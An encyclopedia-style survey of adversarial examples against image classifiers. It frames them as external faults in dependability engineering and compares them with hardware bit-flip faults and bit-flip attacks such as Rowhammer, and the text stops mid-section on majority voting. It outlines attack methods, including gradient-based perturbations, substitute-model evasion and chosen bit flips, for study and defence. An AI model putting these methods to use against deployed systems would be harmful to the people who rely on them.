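# Adversarial examples as external faults in deep learning, and the growth of adversarial robustness research

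## Neural-network classifiers, faults and the discovery of adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model answers wrongly while a person would still give the original answer. In the usual illustration, changing every pixel of a photograph by an amount too small to notice makes a program that had labelled it "panda" label it "gibbon". The processor still computes correctly and the memory still holds the right numbers, so engineers who study dependable computing class the cause of the error as an external fault. The field that tries to build models able to withstand adversarial examples is called adversarial robustness.

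### How a classifier works

An image classifier is a function that takes an image as a list of numbers and returns a score for each class. A grey image has one number per pixel, and a colour image has three (red, green and blue). The class with the highest score is the classifier's answer. Most of the early papers use MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Its images are 28 by 28 grey pixels, so a digit classifier takes 784 numbers and returns ten scores. In this report, x is the image, y is its correct label and f(x) is the class the model picks.

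A neural network computes class scores from pixels using weights, often millions of them. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. The weights are learned in training rather than set by hand. A loss function J(θ, x, y), where θ stands for all the weights, is close to zero when the correct class gets a high score and large when it does not. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss rises or falls as each weight changes. The training program shifts each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with more labelled images, many thousands of times.

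After training, the weights stay fixed and the model classifies new images. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) separates a training stage from a deployment stage, and adversarial examples belong to deployment. Anyone with a copy of the model can still compute gradients at that stage. The calculation that gives the slope of the loss for each weight also gives its slope for each pixel, which shows which pixels to brighten and which to darken to make the model's answer worse.

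Ordinary testing does not reveal a classifier's vulnerability to adversarial examples. Developers hold back some labelled images and count how many the model classifies correctly, which is a fair test as long as the images it receives later resemble the ones it trained on. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020) explain in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* that the guarantees of standard learning theory hold only when training, test and deployment data are drawn independently from the same probability distribution. An attacker can choose inputs that do not meet this condition.

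### The formal definition

Take an image x that the model classifies correctly, so that f(x) = y. A perturbation δ is a list of changes, one for each number in the image. The altered image x + δ is an adversarial example when

f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars denote a norm, which measures the overall size of the changes as a single number. The perturbation budget ε is the largest size the attacker may use. The result must also remain an image, so every pixel must stay between black and white. This kind of attack is untargeted because any wrong class counts as a success, whereas a targeted attack aims for one particular wrong class.

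The literature mostly uses two norms. L∞ ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any single value. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An image of four grey pixels can show how they differ.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | L∞ | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 120 | 60 | 200 | 33 | | |
| Perturbation A | +8 | −8 | −8 | +8 | 8 | 16 |
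| Perturbation B | 0 | 0 | −16 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

A and B have the same L2 norm, because √(8² + 8² + 8² + 8²) = √(16²) = 16, but B's L∞ norm is twice A's. An L∞ budget of 8 therefore permits A, which changes all four pixels by 8, and rules out B, which changes only one pixel, by 16.

Digital images commonly store each value in eight bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers tend to divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. An L∞ budget of 8/255, a very common choice for colour photographs, lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 on the original scale, or about 3% of the range. A value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. Budgets in different norms are not interchangeable. If an attacker changes all 784 values of an MNIST digit by 8/255, the L∞ size of the change is about 0.03, but its L2 size is 28 times that, about 0.88.

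The norm is a stand-in for whether a person would still give the original answer, which no formula captures. Serban and colleagues consider the choice of distance an open question and mention one alternative, the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much brightness must be moved, and how far, to turn one picture into the other.

### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineers had agreed on terms for what goes wrong in computers well before anyone attacked a deep network. The most often cited definitions come from Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues' 2004 paper *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, which grew out of committee work begun in 1980. A failure is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause, or judged cause, of an error.

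Suppose the programmer of a calendar app got the leap-year rule wrong. The bad rule is the fault. It can sit in the phone for years without doing anything, and Avižienis and colleagues would call it dormant. On 29 February the app runs the rule and stores the date as 1 March. That wrong date in memory is the error. When a reminder for 1 March goes off a day early, the user receives wrong service, which is the failure. If the phone corrects the date before any reminder is due and before anyone looks at the screen, there is a fault and an error but no failure.

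For a classifier, the failure is the wrong label that the user receives, and the error is the wrong numbers inside the network that led to it. An adversarial example is harder to place in this scheme because it comes from outside, unlike the leap-year bug, which was in the app from the start.

### From spam filters to the panda

People were defeating classifiers on purpose long before 2013. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field by two of its participants, traces the first work to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, studied spam filters. The filters were linear, meaning that they gave each word a weight and added up the weights. A spammer could get a message under the threshold by misspelling a few "bad" words and adding "good" ones, while keeping the text readable. Starting with the words that had the largest weights kept the number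 of edits low. Some defenders responded by training filters with more even weights, so that a spammer would have to change more words.

Some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would do better. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested a detector for malicious PDF files and found that their most aggressive evasion strategy worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files. The detector was a nonlinear support vector machine (SVM), which places the boundary between two classes as far as it can from the training examples on either side. Biggio and Roli recall reading this result and asking what would happen if somebody designed an attack specifically for the nonlinear classifier. An attacker can use the gradient of the classifier's function to find which features to change, however complicated the function is.

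*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) developed that idea. The work dates from 2013, and 2017 is the date of the online copy. Šrndić and Laskov were among its authors. The attack requires a score g(x) that is positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones. It computes the gradient of g at the malicious sample and takes a small step in the direction that lowers g. If the sample is then more than a distance d_max from the original, the attack moves it back within that limit. It repeats these steps until g stops falling. The limit d_max plays the same role as ε.

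On MNIST, the attack made a linear SVM classify a "3" as a "7", although the altered digit looked only faintly like a 7. In the PDF experiment, which was closer to a real attack, Biggio and colleagues allowed only additions to the file's keywords, because removing objects from a PDF tends to corrupt it. Adding 5 to 10 keywords almost always got a malicious file past a linear SVM tuned to raise false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files. Attackers who could not look inside the detector did nearly as well. They trained a substitute on 100 sample files and the detector's classification of each, and attacks computed on the substitute also worked on the original detector.

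At first, neural networks seemed much harder to evade. Biggio and colleagues attributed this to flat regions in the network's function, where the gradient is close to zero and the attack's search stalls after a few steps. Evasion increased when they added a term that drew the search towards typical harmless files, which suggests that the apparent robustness was at least partly due to a weakness in the attack.

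Christian Szegedy and colleagues found the same phenomenon in the same year. According to Biggio and Roli, the work behind *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) began as an attempt to interpret what deep networks had learned, not to defend against spammers or virus writers. Szegedy's group looked for the smallest change to an image that would change the network's classification. They expected the object or its background to change substantially, but the changes were almost invisible. The paper introduced the term "adversarial example".

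*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) summarised the findings a year later. A standard optimisation routine (L-BFGS, constrained to keep pixel values in range) reliably found adversarial examples. On some datasets, including ImageNet, a large photograph collection, people could not tell the altered pictures from the originals by eye. Simple one-layer classifiers had the same weakness. The strangest finding was that several networks would often misclassify the same altered image, even when they had different designs or were trained on different images. This is hard to explain if the mistakes were accidents of one network's training.

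The first figure in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* shows a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an image network developed at Google, classified as "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues added a perturbation that looks like coloured static, which they computed from the gradient in a single step using their fast gradient sign method. The resulting image still looks like the same panda, but GoogLeNet classified it as "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. It classified the static alone as "nematode" with 8.2% confidence. The perturbation budget was ε = 0.007 in the L∞ norm, which is the smallest step an eight-bit image can record on the scale GoogLeNet uses internally. Each value therefore changed by about one brightness level out of 255, an eighth of what a budget of 8/255 allows.

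The two discoveries of 2013 produced two formulations of the problem. Szegedy's group looked for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, while Biggio's looked for the most damaging one within a fixed distance. Biggio and Roli think the smallest perturbation measures a model's sensitivity well but its security poorly, because an attacker who can perturb the input further will do so, up to the limit. The definition with a budget ε follows the security tradition.

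### Attackers and accuracy

Whether an attack is possible depends on the attacker. A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. NIST describes the white-box assumption as very strong, but justifies it as a way to test a system against the worst case. Black-box attackers usually know more than the name suggests. Biggio and Roli point out that anyone attacking an animal classifier already knows that its features are pixels and that its training data were pictures of animals. Serban and colleagues warn that the hypothetical attacker in a threat model may bear no relation to the attackers a given system faces.

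An attacker using adversarial examples changes only the inputs a trained model receives in use, whereas data poisoning corrupts the training data and so produces a faulty model.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The two can differ greatly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network (a type of neural network common at the time) that misclassified 0.94% of the MNIST test digits, a clean accuracy of about 99%. A network of the same kind misclassified 89.4% under the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.25, a robust accuracy of 10.6%, and its average confidence in the wrong answers was 97.6%. Although this ε allows each pixel to change by a quarter of the brightness range, Goodfellow and colleagues defended it on the ground that an MNIST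 pixel records little more than ink or no ink, and that people read the altered digits without difficulty.

The 10.6% figure applies to one attack at one budget, and a stronger attack could lower it. Biggio and Roli therefore recommend plotting accuracy against a growing budget, in a graph called a security evaluation curve. A classifier with higher accuracy on clean inputs than another may also lose accuracy faster as ε increases, so a buyer who compares only clean accuracy may choose the one that degrades faster.

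## Why an adversarial example counts as an external fault

Whether a fault is external depends on where the system's boundary lies. Avižienis and colleagues define a system as an entity that interacts with other entities, which may be computers, people or the physical world. Those other entities form its environment, and the boundary is the frontier between the system and its environment. For an image classifier, the obvious boundary encloses the trained network and the computer that runs it. Pixels enter and a label leaves, so a person who alters the pixels before they enter is acting from outside.

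### Eight viewpoints on a fault

Origin is only one of eight viewpoints from which Avižienis and colleagues classify faults. Each viewpoint has two possible values.

| Viewpoint | Values | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Phase | development / operational | whether the fault arose while people were building the system or while it was in use |
| Boundary | internal / external | which side of the system boundary it came from |
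| Cause | natural / human-made | whether people had a part in it |
| Dimension | hardware / software | whether it affects the physical device, or programs and data |
| Objective | malicious / nonmalicious | whether somebody meant to do harm |
| Intent | deliberate / nondeliberate | whether a harmless-minded person chose the action or slipped |
| Capability | accidental / incompetence | whether that person was competent to do the job |
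| Persistence | permanent / transient | whether it stays or passes |

Eight viewpoints with two values each would allow 256 combinations, but most of them make no sense. For example, a cosmic ray has no objective, and a saboteur's competence is irrelevant. Avižienis and colleagues identified 31 likely combinations and sorted them into three partly overlapping groups: development faults, which arise before the system goes into use; physical faults, which affect hardware; and interaction faults, which come from outside. An interaction fault always belongs to the operational phase, because it arises when something in the place of use, such as a user, a power supply or an intruder, interacts with the system.

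"Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing" calls an external fault with a malicious objective an attack, which is also the ordinary word for it. The paper defines robustness as dependability with respect to external faults, so "adversarial robustness" fits a usage older than the field.

A vulnerability is an internal fault that enables an external fault to harm the system. Avižienis and colleagues state in one passage that an external fault cannot cause an error without a vulnerability, but they soften this to "usually" in another. They apply the idea to physical faults as well as attacks, comparing an intruder who exploits a software flaw with radiation that "exploits" a lack of shielding. Their example of a software vulnerability is an unchecked buffer, a fixed stretch of memory into which a program copies incoming data without checking its length. An attacker who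 sends too much data overwrites the adjacent memory. The oversized message is the external fault, and the missing check, a programmer's oversight, is the vulnerability.

### From altered pixels to a wrong label

The panda example follows the same sequence. The external fault enters when the program loads x + δ instead of x. The vulnerability is already in the learned weights, which make the class scores change steeply when many pixels shift slightly in the right directions. It does no harm while the network classifies ordinary photographs of pandas. With the altered photograph, the sums in the first layer differ slightly from those for the original, and the difference grows through the later layers until the score for "gibbon" exceeds the score for "panda". Those wrong internal values are the error, and the label "gibbon" is the failure.

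The internal values an adversarial image produces are wrong only by comparison with what the network would need to compute to output "panda". If a memory chip corrupts a weight, an engineer can find the error by running the same image through the same network on a healthy machine and comparing the numbers. With an adversarial image, the numbers match on both machines.

This matters for fault tolerance, the part of dependability engineering that tries to keep a service correct when faults occur. A widely used method is to run the same calculation in several channels and compare the results. Avižienis and colleagues explain that identical channels can be enough against physical faults, assuming hardware components fail independently, but that development faults that reproduce reliably require channels with separate designs. Two computers running GoogLeNet will therefore catch a flipped bit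 in one of them, but both will label the altered panda "gibbon". Running two different networks may help less than expected, since Szegedy's group found that networks with different designs often misclassify the same altered image.

The chain can also continue past the classifier, or stop before it causes harm. One component's service failure is an external fault for the next component, so a wrong label from a car's camera network becomes a faulty input to the software that plans the car's path. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, includes a post-processing step between the model and the action. This step might check the model's output for plausibility or compare it with a redundant calculation. He counts a safety-related failure only when the step fails to compensate for the model's error and the result can lead to an unsafe action.

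### Where six faults belong

The classification below covers six familiar problems and draws the system boundary around the trained network and its computer. It omits intent and capability, which apply only to nonmalicious human faults, because none of the six is that kind of fault.

| Fault | Phase | Boundary | Cause | Dimension | Objective | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmic ray flips a memory bit | operational | external | natural | hardware | none | transient |
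| Manufacturing defect in a chip | development | internal | natural | hardware | none | permanent |
| Attacker flips a memory bit | operational | external | human-made | hardware | malicious | transient |
| Sensor noise | operational | external | natural | hardware | none | transient |
| Poisoned training set | development | internal | human-made | software | malicious | permanent |
| Adversarial image | operational | external | human-made | software | malicious | transient |

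Four of these rows follow cases that Avižienis and colleagues discuss. They classify production defects as natural faults. They also classify noisy input lines as natural faults that enter from outside, and they treat all faults of that kind as physical. Their example of a deliberately caused memory error is someone heating a computer's memory with a hairdryer until the errors defeat the software's security.

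The other two rows are extensions by analogy. A poisoned training set resembles a Trojan horse, which somebody plants during development to do harm later. An adversarial image resembles the oversized message sent to the unchecked buffer. Some entries could change with the details. For example, an adversarial sticker that stays on a road sign for months is hard to call transient.

In this table "external" and "hardware" are answers to different questions. One records where a fault came from and the other what it affects. The cosmic ray and the hairdryer are both external and hardware, a manufacturing defect is internal and hardware, and an adversarial image is external and software. Writers who contrast "external faults" with "hardware faults" are therefore using shorthand, and the contrast they usually have in mind is easier to state in symbols. Write the network's label as f(x; θ) instead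 of f(x), so that the weights show as well as the image. An adversarial example replaces this with

f(x + δ; θ),

where the weights and the arithmetic are untouched. A fault in the memory that holds the weights replaces it with

f(x; θ + Δ),

where Δ is the change to the weights and the image is untouched. (A fault in the processor may instead corrupt a value partway through the calculation.) So the usual contrast is between altering what goes into the machine and altering the machine. The change δ affects one image, whereas Δ affects every image the network classifies until somebody reloads the weights.

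Both internal and external faults can be malicious. *A Theory of Fault-Tolerant Learning* (2024) uses the term "adversarial faults" for attacks that flip chosen bits in a network's weights. These flips are hardware faults as well as attacks, and they can badly damage the network's performance.

### Measuring tolerance to faulty inputs

Galloway, Golubeva and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem*, explicitly proposed treating adversarial examples as external faults. Most earlier work on fault tolerance in neural networks dealt with internal faults, such as neurons that stop working. Galloway and colleagues argued that a full account must also treat the input as a source of faults. They also adopted a goal from fault-tolerance engineering, that performance should decline gradually as a fault gets worse, across many kinds of fault. Robust accuracy at a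 single ε cannot show whether a model meets this goal.

Their measure is mutual information, the amount that a model's answer T reveals about the true label Y:

I(T; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | T).

H(Y) is the entropy of the labels, which is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before seeing the model's answer. H(Y | T) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. For ten equally common digits, H(Y) is log₂ 10, about 3.3 bits. The digits in SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, are not equally common, and its test set has an entropy of 3.2 bits. Mutual information can be at its maximum even when accuracy is zero. For example, a model that always answers one digit too high is never right, but anyone who knows about the error can recover the correct digit every time, so the mutual information is still the full 3.2 bits.

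Galloway and colleagues compared two small networks of four layers and about 181,000 weights. They trained one with weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small, and the other without. They then took 1,000 random SVHN test images, converted them to grey and attacked both networks with increasing strength. The main attack repeated many small gradient steps. They also tried random noise, rotations of up to 30 degrees and smooth deformations of the image. For attacks that add a perturbation, they measured strength as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels,

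20 log₁₀(1 + ‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂).

At 20 decibels the perturbation's L2 norm is a ninth of the image's, and at 6 decibels the two are about equal.

| | Clean accuracy | Information, clean images | Largest fall in information under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| With weight decay | 90% | 2.50 bits | 0.50 bits |
| Without weight decay | 94% | 2.75 bits | 0.75 bits |

The last column refers to an attack that tried to make the networks read each digit as the next one up (and 9 as 0). Galloway and colleagues took the smaller and more gradual fall as a sign that weight decay makes a model more tolerant. The size of the fall is weak evidence for this, because subtracting it from the starting value leaves about 2.0 bits for both networks. The one with weight decay fell less because it started lower.

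A separate test on the same two networks is more persuasive. Galloway and colleagues started from random noise and altered it until a network was fully confident that it showed a given digit. The images made for the network with weight decay contained clearly visible digits, while those made for the other network were mostly noise, with only some digits faintly visible. When they tested each network on the images made for the other, the network with weight decay put its top digit an average of only 28 percentage points ahead of the runner-up, while the other network remained fully confident. All this evidence comes from a workshop paper that tested two small networks on one dataset, on which the best models of the time had reached 98.7% accuracy.

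Accuracy fell to zero under every version of the main attack, but the information that the network's answers gave about the true digit did not. It started to rise again as the attack grew stronger, because the wrong answers became predictable. When the attack aimed at each of the nine wrong digits in turn, the information did reach zero, but it then settled at about 0.2 bits because the network had stopped giving the true digit, so each answer ruled out one digit in ten. Information and accuracy went to zero together only with random noise. This fits the rows for sensor noise and adversarial images in the table of faults, since noise only destroys information while an attacker steers the answer.

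At the end of the attack that turned each digit into the next, mutual information reached its maximum although every answer was wrong. Galloway and colleagues concluded that the model was actually right, because the attack had by then changed each image into a genuine example of the other digit. Their pictures support this, since a person would probably agree with most of the new labels. But mutual information alone could not have shown it, because the measure would also reach its maximum if invisible changes made the network read every 3 as a 4, and so on for the other digits. Every user would then receive a wrong house number, so mutual information can supplement robust accuracy but not replace it.

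Other writers classify adversarial inputs in much the same way. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) lists them among the faults that can appear during operation. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024), which reviewed 160 papers and code repositories, puts adversarial attacks under "external attack", along with attempts to flood a service with traffic and separate from faults inside the service.

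### Objections to the external-fault reading

The obvious objection is that this reading blames the input for a defect of the model. The altered panda is still a perfectly good picture of a panda. The taxonomy also offers a rival description, in which an internal fault lies dormant until some input, which Avižienis and colleagues call an activation pattern, makes it active. Nobody would call 29 February a fault because it exposes a bug in a calendar app, and according to this objection, the altered panda should be treated the same way.

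Under the taxonomy, an intrusion attempt is itself a human-made fault, because somebody acted to make the system misbehave. The fault is "external" because that action came from outside the system, but this label doesn't determine who has to repair what. The vulnerability is still an internal fault, and it may well be what needs repair.

Still, the objection has some force. Suppose an unaltered photograph happened to have the same pixels as the altered panda. The network would classify it as a gibbon because of the same weakness, and people would call it an ordinary test error. The external-fault label therefore depends on how the image was produced and doesn't explain the network's behaviour. It is mainly useful for deciding whether to plan for an attacker.

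A network can fail even when it computes exactly what its training produced, just as the calendar app failed while running exactly as its programmer had written it. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against a system's function, which is what people intend it to do, and GoogLeNet's function is to label photographs correctly. In *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) similarly point out that faults introduced in training can make a network misbehave even when the code that builds it has no bugs.

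There is a harder version of this. Everyone expects a classifier to make some mistakes, and Morovati, Nikanjam and Khomh (2024), in *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software*, note that an incorrect classification does not necessarily indicate a fault. If the buyer accepted 94% accuracy, a wrong label on one image in seventeen is what the buyer agreed to. Burton gives this a formal shape. Let A(i) mean that an input i satisfies the assumptions about the operating conditions, and let G(i, M(i)) mean that the system's output M(i) meets its guarantees. Ideally, for every possible input i,

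A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)).

Nobody can prove this for a realistic system, so in practice the developer settles for a probability:

P(G | A) ≥ AC.

AC is the lowest acceptable probability that the guarantees hold over the inputs the system receives in operation. If AC is 0.99 and adversarial images make up one in a million of those inputs, a network could misclassify all of the adversarial images and still pass easily. Once an attacker chooses the inputs, every one may be adversarial, and the measured failure rate no longer applies. A single wrong label may fall within the agreed error rate, but that rate does not measure an attacker's ability to produce wrong labels at will. A developer who cares about this ability has to name it in the guarantees. Burton lists sensitivity to adversarial examples among the properties that guarantees can cover.

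This suggests that the real fault may be a missing specification. Burton considers it infeasible to specify the correct output for every input in all but the most trivial applications, and machine learning uses training data instead. For Avižienis and colleagues, a service that complies with its written description but is still unacceptable to the user reveals a specification fault. They admit that this can make failures "subjective and disputable". On this view, small changes to the input can change a network's answer because nobody required the answer to stay the same.

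The missing requirement is easy enough to write down for a given set of images:

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Writing the requirement down, however, would not change GoogLeNet's weights, and the network would still classify the altered panda as a gibbon. The omission helps explain how the vulnerability got into the network, but the vulnerability is a separate fault that needs its own fix. The requirement can also be wrong. If ε is large enough to turn a 5 into a real 6, a network that still answers "5" meets the requirement but misclassifies the image.

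Developers who know about adversarial examples have less excuse for leaving a network unprotected than developers did in 2013. Some may still do so because protection is expensive or reduces performance. Avižienis and colleagues would class that decision as a deliberate but nonmalicious development fault, which generally results from a trade-off.

Moving the system boundary changes how some faults are classified. If the system includes the camera as well as the network, noise from the camera's electronics becomes an internal fault. Someone who alters the image file between the camera and the network is still an outsider, but now has to tamper with the inside of the system. A sticker on a road sign is external under either boundary. For the network considered as a component, a bad picture from the camera is still an external fault. A claim that a fault is external is therefore incomplete unless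 it specifies which system or component the fault is external to.

### Deep-learning faults as developers' mistakes

Many software researchers use the word "fault" more narrowly. Humbatova and colleagues studied 1,059 items from the code-hosting site GitHub and the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, and interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners about problems they had encountered. They organized the faults they found into a hierarchy with 92 specific types, 27 of which came only from the interviews. Typical examples are badly chosen learning parameters and unrepresentative training data. They then surveyed another 21 developers and found that 13 of the 15 broader categories had each been encountered by at least half of them.

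In *TOPOMAP*, De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella (2026) restate the definition behind that work, in which a deep-learning fault is a component's inadequacy for its task, caused by a human mistake during development or training. They reserve "failure" for the observed misbehaviour, such as a wrong prediction. Under these definitions, an adversarial image is at most a test input that exposes a fault.

A team can train a network by the best available methods, make no identifiable mistake, and still produce one that an attacker can fool. The narrow definition of a fault covers a badly chosen loss function, but it does not obviously cover a weakness that so many competently built networks share. This is reasonable for people who build debugging tools. Morovati and colleagues show a script from Stack Overflow with faults in lines 15 and 16, where the developer chose the wrong loss function and the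 wrong performance metric. A tool can flag those lines, but it could not flag a line that causes a network to classify an altered image of a panda as a gibbon.

The two literatures also put errors and faults in opposite order. Morovati and colleagues define an error as a programmer's mistake and a fault as the manifestation of an error, whereas Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the cause of an error.

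Burton keeps the older chain but renames its first steps. He uses "insufficiency" for what Avižienis and colleagues would call a vulnerability in the model. Limits in the training data or the architecture may cause the insufficiency, and certain inputs, the triggering conditions, expose it and lead to an erroneous output. Nobody needs to have made a mistake, and the triggering input need not be a fault. He sets aside errors from faulty hardware or software in the platform that runs the model, because established safety standards already cover them.

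### Malfunction, insufficiency and attack in car safety

Burton's terms come from the car industry, which has had to decide which engineers handle which kinds of problems. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) usually cited as ISO 21448, lists which standards cover which causes of hazards. The examples in the table below are invented, and all concern a network that reads road signs.

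| Category | Standard | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | ISO 26262 | a stuck memory cell changes one of the network's weights |
| Insufficiency | ISO 21448 | low sun makes the network misread a stop sign |
| Attack | ISO/SAE 21434 | somebody puts a sticker on the sign, designed to make the network misread it |

ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, whether the cause is a random hardware failure or a systematic failure such as a software bug. It assumes that the function would be safe if the equipment worked as intended. ISO 21448 covers cases where this assumption fails because a system can behave dangerously even without the faults that ISO 26262 covers. ISO lists a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input among the possible causes and says such factors are particularly relevant to machine learning. In the same document, ISO acknowledges that these insufficiencies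 could be interpreted as systematic faults, but it treats them separately because they call for different measures.

An adversarial sticker involves both an attack and an insufficiency in the network. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats from its scope, so the attack falls under ISO/SAE 21434. But the weakness that the sticker exploits looks very much like the lack of robustness that ISO 21448 describes, and low sun might expose it too. A security team and a safety team could therefore work on the same property of the same network under different standards. ISO/SAE 21434 (SAE International, *Road Vehicles*, 2021) sets requirements for managing cybersecurity risk but does not prescribe specific technology or solutions.

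ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, deals specifically with AI components but keeps the division between malfunction and insufficiency. It adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 for insufficiencies, adding a model of their causes. ISO describes the scope as covering output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors, and does not mention attacks.

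*Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) notes that engineering guidelines treat natural perturbations as safety hazards and adversarial ones as security hazards, because an adversary exploits a weakness on purpose, but that machine-learning papers often use "safety" loosely for both. The car industry shows no sign of merging the two categories. ISO has registered a second edition of ISO 21448 as a new project, and the draft scope on the project's French-language page, *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue*, still excludes cybersecurity threats.

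## Hardware faults and adversarial inputs compared in experiments

Hardware faults can affect more parts of a deep learning system than adversarial perturbations, which change only the input image. In *Special Session*, a survey of fault-tolerant deep learning, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2022) point out that hardware faults can also corrupt the stored weights, the intermediate results and the circuits that multiply and add. They therefore expect defences against adversarial noise to give only limited protection against hardware faults. Several experiments suggest that the most common defence against adversarial examples even makes a network less tolerant of hardware faults.

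### From a flipped bit to a wrong label

A transient fault corrupts a value without damaging the device. It is usually a bit flip, in which a stored 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. *RAPID-DNN* (Debnath, Guha and colleagues, 2026) lists causes including radiation, unstable voltage, heat, ageing, and running a chip too fast or at too low a voltage. A stuck-at fault is permanent. The memory cell always reads 0, or always reads 1, whatever the program writes to it, which does no harm until the program needs the other value.

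A single wrong weight affects every sum that uses it, and later layers take in the resulting errors. The label often stays the same anyway, because some layers discard small changes. The label also depends only on which class has the highest score, so a small error matters only when the top two scores are close.

The size of the error depends on which bit flips. Networks commonly store each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the mantissa. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of 0.15625, which is 1.25 × 2⁻³. Flipping the 16th bit of the mantissa (the 1.25) changes the weight by less than 0.00001. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent changes the weight to 1.25 × 2¹²⁵, or about 5 × 10³⁷, which is large enough to dominate the rest of the calculation.

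In the five networks where Hong and colleagues compared the two directions of bit flip, only flips from 0 to 1 did serious damage. Most weights already lie between −1 and 1, and a flip from 1 to 0 in the exponent can only move them closer to zero.

Many chips run networks whose weights have been converted to 8-bit integers, a process called quantisation. The chip multiplies each stored integer by a scaling factor to recover the approximate weight. Flipping bit n changes the integer by 2ⁿ, so a single flip changes it by at most 128, half of its range. When Hong and colleagues converted a small digit classifier to this format, the share of weights where a single flip could cause a serious problem fell from 49% to zero.

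### Random flips and chosen flips

Hong and colleagues examined 19 image networks and called a weight vulnerable if flipping one of its bits could make the network lose more than a tenth of its accuracy. They tested every bit of every weight in the eight MNIST networks. The same test would have taken 942 days on VGG16, which has 138 million weights, so for the largest networks they sampled 20,000 weights and flipped only the top exponent bit. In 18 of the 19 networks, between 40% and 51% of the weights were vulnerable.

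A random bit flip does serious damage only if it hits the right bit of a vulnerable weight. For VGG16, Hong and colleagues divided the share of vulnerable weights, 42.1%, by the 32 bits in each weight to estimate a chance of about 1.3% per flip, which they consider conservative. But if flips act independently, 100 of them would have about a 73% chance of doing serious damage (1 − 0.987¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.73).

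Results differ for networks with 8-bit weights. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) tested an 8-bit version of ResNet-18, an 18-layer network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Flipping 100 random bits lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point, but flipping 13 chosen bits out of 93 million lowered it from 69.8% to 0.1%, which is no better than guessing.

Rakin and colleagues found those bits using a method similar to the fast gradient sign method, applied to stored bits instead of pixels. Their search computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every bit. In each layer, it flips the bit with the largest gradient, records the new loss and restores the bit. It then flips the bit that produced the highest loss, leaves it flipped and starts the next round. In *Mind the Scaling Factors*, Fasfous, Frickenstein and colleagues (2022) put the odds of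 the same 13 flips happening by chance at about 1 in 10⁹⁵.

Chosen bit flips are hardware faults, but they therefore have more in common with adversarial examples than with flips caused by cosmic rays. However, an attacker who alters inputs computes a new perturbation for each image and can reduce accuracy to zero. An attacker who flips bits must use the same flips for every image, and Rakin and colleagues could reduce their networks' accuracy only to the level of random guessing.

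Attackers can flip bits without physical access to the machine. In a technique called Rowhammer, a program reads the same rows of memory over and over until cells in a neighbouring row lose their values. Hong and colleagues simulated this attack on networks with floating-point weights, using records from 12 memory set-ups. An attacker who could aim the flips needed a median of 64 attempts to find a usable memory location, and at worst 4,679, which would take about 16 minutes. An attacker who could not aim the flips still did serious damage to VGG16 in an average of 15.6 out of 25 runs.

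Random faults are not always harmless to 8-bit networks, either. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model, at a rate of 3 random flips per 10,000 bits. Most trials hardly affected the model, but in 26 of them its ability to predict text collapsed, and in some of those a single flipped bit was enough to reproduce the collapse. This fault rate is nearly 300 times that of Rakin and colleagues' 100 random flips, so the result is compatible with the evidence that a few random flips are usually harmless to an 8-bit network.

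### Why voting works for one and not the other

One way to run a calculation in several channels is triple modular redundancy, a majority vote among three copies. Suppose hardware faults make each copy of a classifier return a wrong label with probability p = 0.01, and the copies fail independently. The vote can go wrong only if at least two copies fail, and the probability of that is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.000297 + 0.000001 ≈ 0.0003.

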